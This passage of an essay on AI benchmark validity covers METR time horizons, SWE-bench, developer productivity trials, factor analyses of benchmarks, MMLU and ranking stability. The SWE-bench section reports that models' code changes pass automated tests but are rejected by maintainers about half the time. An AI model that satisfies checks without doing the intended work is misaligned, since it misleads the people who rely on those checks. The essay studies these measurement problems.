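The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how this affects the horizons and their growth rate. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than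 10% in every version of the analysis, because doubling every human time, for example, doubles every horizon and leaves the growth rate the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Human completion times are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. By May 2026, METR was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on this set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also partly estimates of how long people would need.

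### Code that passes its tests

Work samples also have to be marked, and automatic marking may check only part of what an employer wants. In SWE-bench, an AI system writes code changes to fix real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether the changes work. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review changes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons that included poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. METR adjusted this figure to account for maintainers also rejecting some changes written by people.

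A model that passes the tests on 70% of problems might therefore produce an acceptable change for only about 35%. The reason resembles Davis's point about exams. Programmers write tests to check whether a change works, and they can usually rely on a human colleague to follow the project's conventions, but a model can pass the same tests without following those conventions.

METR has found a similar drop on other software tasks when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks,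 but they suggest that a horizon of a working week applies to work a program can check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the same models, and the companies may define success differently. The direction of the gap is consistent with the maintainers' verdicts.

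### Trials of developers' productivity

Even accepted code does not show how much time a model saves. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. With AI allowed, they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The models dated from early 2025 and already had impressive benchmark scores.

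METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) links to an update on the results. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But a test that samples real work depends on workers being willing to do some of it without AI, and many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do that way. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial may have underestimated the benefit.

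One solution is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This design prevents participants from choosing the tasks, but it covers only one task. It also compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

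### Whether work samples escape the sceptics' objections

Sühr and colleagues' objection about the heart-rate monitor on a robot arm has little force against a work sample that nobody uses to infer a hidden trait. If a client needs a spreadsheet and a model produces a good one, the client doesn't need to know whether the model has the human ability to make spreadsheets.

The objection applies again when someone generalises from the sampled tasks. A person who can do one eight-hour programming task can usually do many others, and can also ask a colleague what an unclear instruction means. A reader who hears that a model has an eight-hour horizon may assume the same of the model, repeating the analogy with human tests. METR rejects that reading, saying that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because METR's tasks resemble what a new hire could do without knowing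 the project, come mainly from software, and have clearer goals than most work.

Sceptics usually ask whether an exam's makers calibrated it on the right test-takers. With a work sample, it also matters whether the makers chose the right tasks. GDPval covers more occupations than METR's tests, but METR's tests involve longer chains of steps. Neither is a random sample of the tasks in any job, and both favour work that a stranger can do from written instructions.

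These tests can also be contaminated, since a model can memorise a published task as easily as a published exam question. METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only through providers that agree not to retain the data.

### Separating size from capability

Work samples cost more than exams, so it would be useful to know whether scores on exam-like tests predict scores on work-like tests across models. They probably do to some extent, because benchmark scores share a strong general factor. But that factor partly reflects model size, and a score that tracked only size would be of little use to a buyer comparing two models of the same size.

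Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a way to separate the two. In its simplest form, with one capability, his model has two steps:

capability = f(size) + u

score = λ × capability + e

Here f(size) is the expected capability of a model that size, u is how far a particular model is above or below that, λ is how strongly the benchmark reflects the capability, and e is measurement error, from causes such as wrong answer keys. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, so the "capability" it estimates is often just model size. Earlier methods that predict scores from size leave out measurement error, so their estimates of capability include quirks of particular benchmarks.

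Suppose f is 0 and u is +1 for a small model, while f is 2 and u is −0.5 for a large one. Their capabilities, f + u, are 1 and 1.5. A buyer should prefer the large model, but a developer looking for good training methods should study the small one, because it does better than its size suggests.

Kearns's model fitted a large collection of benchmark results better than ordinary factor analysis did, by measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit it more accurately than the methods based on size. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that did well on one task still tended to do well on others.

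### One capability or many

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to the question about work. It uses scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu calls four of them economic benchmarks because they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two τ-Bench tests. The other eight cover subjects such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Of the 421 model configurations he kept, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort, so some of the 96 are the same model at different settings.

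Zhu asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks don't. He tested this in two ways, and fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks have a separate factor behind them. The strongest dimension accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of total variation (one per benchmark), or 79%. The second accounted for 0.91, which is below the maximum of about 1.57 expected for a second dimension in random data of the same size. By this comparison, there is only one factor, so the economic benchmarks do not have a separate one.

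Most developers of leading models do not publish the models' sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. He had predicted that, in a three-factor analysis, adjusting for date would lower the main factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and he reported the prediction as failed. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the narrow miss is weak evidence either way. After the adjustment, the rule still found only one factor. The economic benchmarks grouped together when Zhu forced the analysis to keep three factors, but he treats that result as exploratory.

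In the predictive test, each method predicts the hidden scores on one economic benchmark from the scores on the other eleven benchmarks. The table shows how much of the variation in the hidden scores each method explained, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used to predict the hidden benchmark | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and size information only | 46% |
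| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

Three factors predicted scores on the four economic benchmarks better than a single average did. They lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with scores scaled to a variance of 1. The improvement was clear for three of the benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth. It held when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, but the single average did better when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse.

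The structural test therefore detected one dimension, while the predictive test detected useful information in more than one. The results can differ because the structural test requires a second factor to be stronger than chance would produce among only 96 configurations, whereas a prediction can improve measurably even if the extra information is slight. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test it passed.

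Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic tests. They capture differences among models that a single average misses, but these differences are not specific to the economic tests, so the predictive result is not evidence of a special capability for paid work.

For someone choosing a model, the 77% matters more than the extra four points. A model's average score on other benchmarks predicts its score on an economic benchmark well. But that average includes the three other economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not test whether the eight non-economic benchmarks alone predict all four. Much of the average's predictive success also comes from comparing older models with newer ones, which are better at nearly everything. A buyer usually chooses between models released at about the same time, and the average may distinguish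 those less well.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found similar regularity with a method that fills in missing benchmark scores from known ones. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predicted scores put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. The method was less accurate at ordering models that were nearly tied.

### The two halves of MMLU

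Even a single exam can combine different abilities. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 downloadable models to MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they divided into STEM and non-STEM using the benchmark's own categories. Ability on the two parts correlated at 0.965 after allowing for measurement error, but a statistical model with two separate abilities predicted hidden answers better than one with a single ability.

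Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU's total score mainly measures recall of facts and gives too little weight to reasoning, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The exam's STEM and non-STEM parts share about 93% of their variation (0.965²), though they are not quite interchangeable. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that the parts do not divide neatly into reasoning and recall, since college biology is in the STEM part and formal logic is in the other. The text features they used to measure a question's complexity explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty across the whole exam.

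Even with a correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM ability, someone choosing between similar models can't assume that the one that is better outside STEM is also better at STEM. If both abilities are normally distributed, a model that is a full standard deviation better than another outside STEM has about a 0.5% chance of being worse at STEM. If it is only a tenth of a standard deviation better, the chance is about 40%.

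Paquin and Jain found this kind of reshuffling near the top of the ranking. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 46 were also in the top 50 outside STEM, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM, so choosing models by total score would get 22% of the STEM list wrong. Much of that error is noise, because there are fewer STEM questions. Random sets with the same number of questions as the STEM set displaced 14.4% of the models, and the difference between 14.4% and 22% could be due to chance.

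### Rankings and scores

Scores may rank models correctly even if they mean little by themselves. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues this in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but thinks they don't explain why researchers who competed for higher scores produced better systems.

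Hardt bases his explanation on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used throughout the 2010s. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not carry over to other collections, even similar ones, but the ranking of models mostly did. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of messy pictures from the web that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

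Hardt does not think that this stability extends to today's language models, for two reasons. First, they have learned from different data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has had more practice on similar questions. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. In the example of the exam that rewarded skill and recall, this would make recall more equal across models.

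The second reason is that developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same difficulties as combining votes. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join, and both rank below A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth place on that task, which raises its average rank to 2, and B takes the lead with its 1.67, although neither A nor B has changed.

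The required answer format can also change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of models with those of another research project on 14 benchmarks. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on average on ten of the benchmarks, but at only 0.25 on the four that required written answers to match a label exactly. This is probably because the other project first showed the models a few examples, which affected how they formatted their answers, while this one showed them none. These figures are rough because only three models were in both projects.

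Sühr and colleagues agree with Hardt that benchmarks can rank models that have learned from the same data, but deny that this supports comparisons with people. They cite studies in which the same models scored quite differently on a recreated version of a test, and others in which results on the original and new versions were unrelated or went in opposite directions. People have not learned from the same data as any model, so their place in a ranking may not hold on another task.

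The ranking of models can be stable even when their comparison with people is not. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on a test, and people average 88%. On a new version, every model loses ten points and people lose two. The models keep their order, with 70%, 75% and 80%, but people move from second place to first with 86%. A developer could still have used the first test to choose the best model, but not to conclude that it was better than people.

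GDPval's graders preferred GPT-5.4's work to professionals' on many tasks, and this reply does not undermine that comparison. It applies when someone infers that the model will also do better than people at the rest of their job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.
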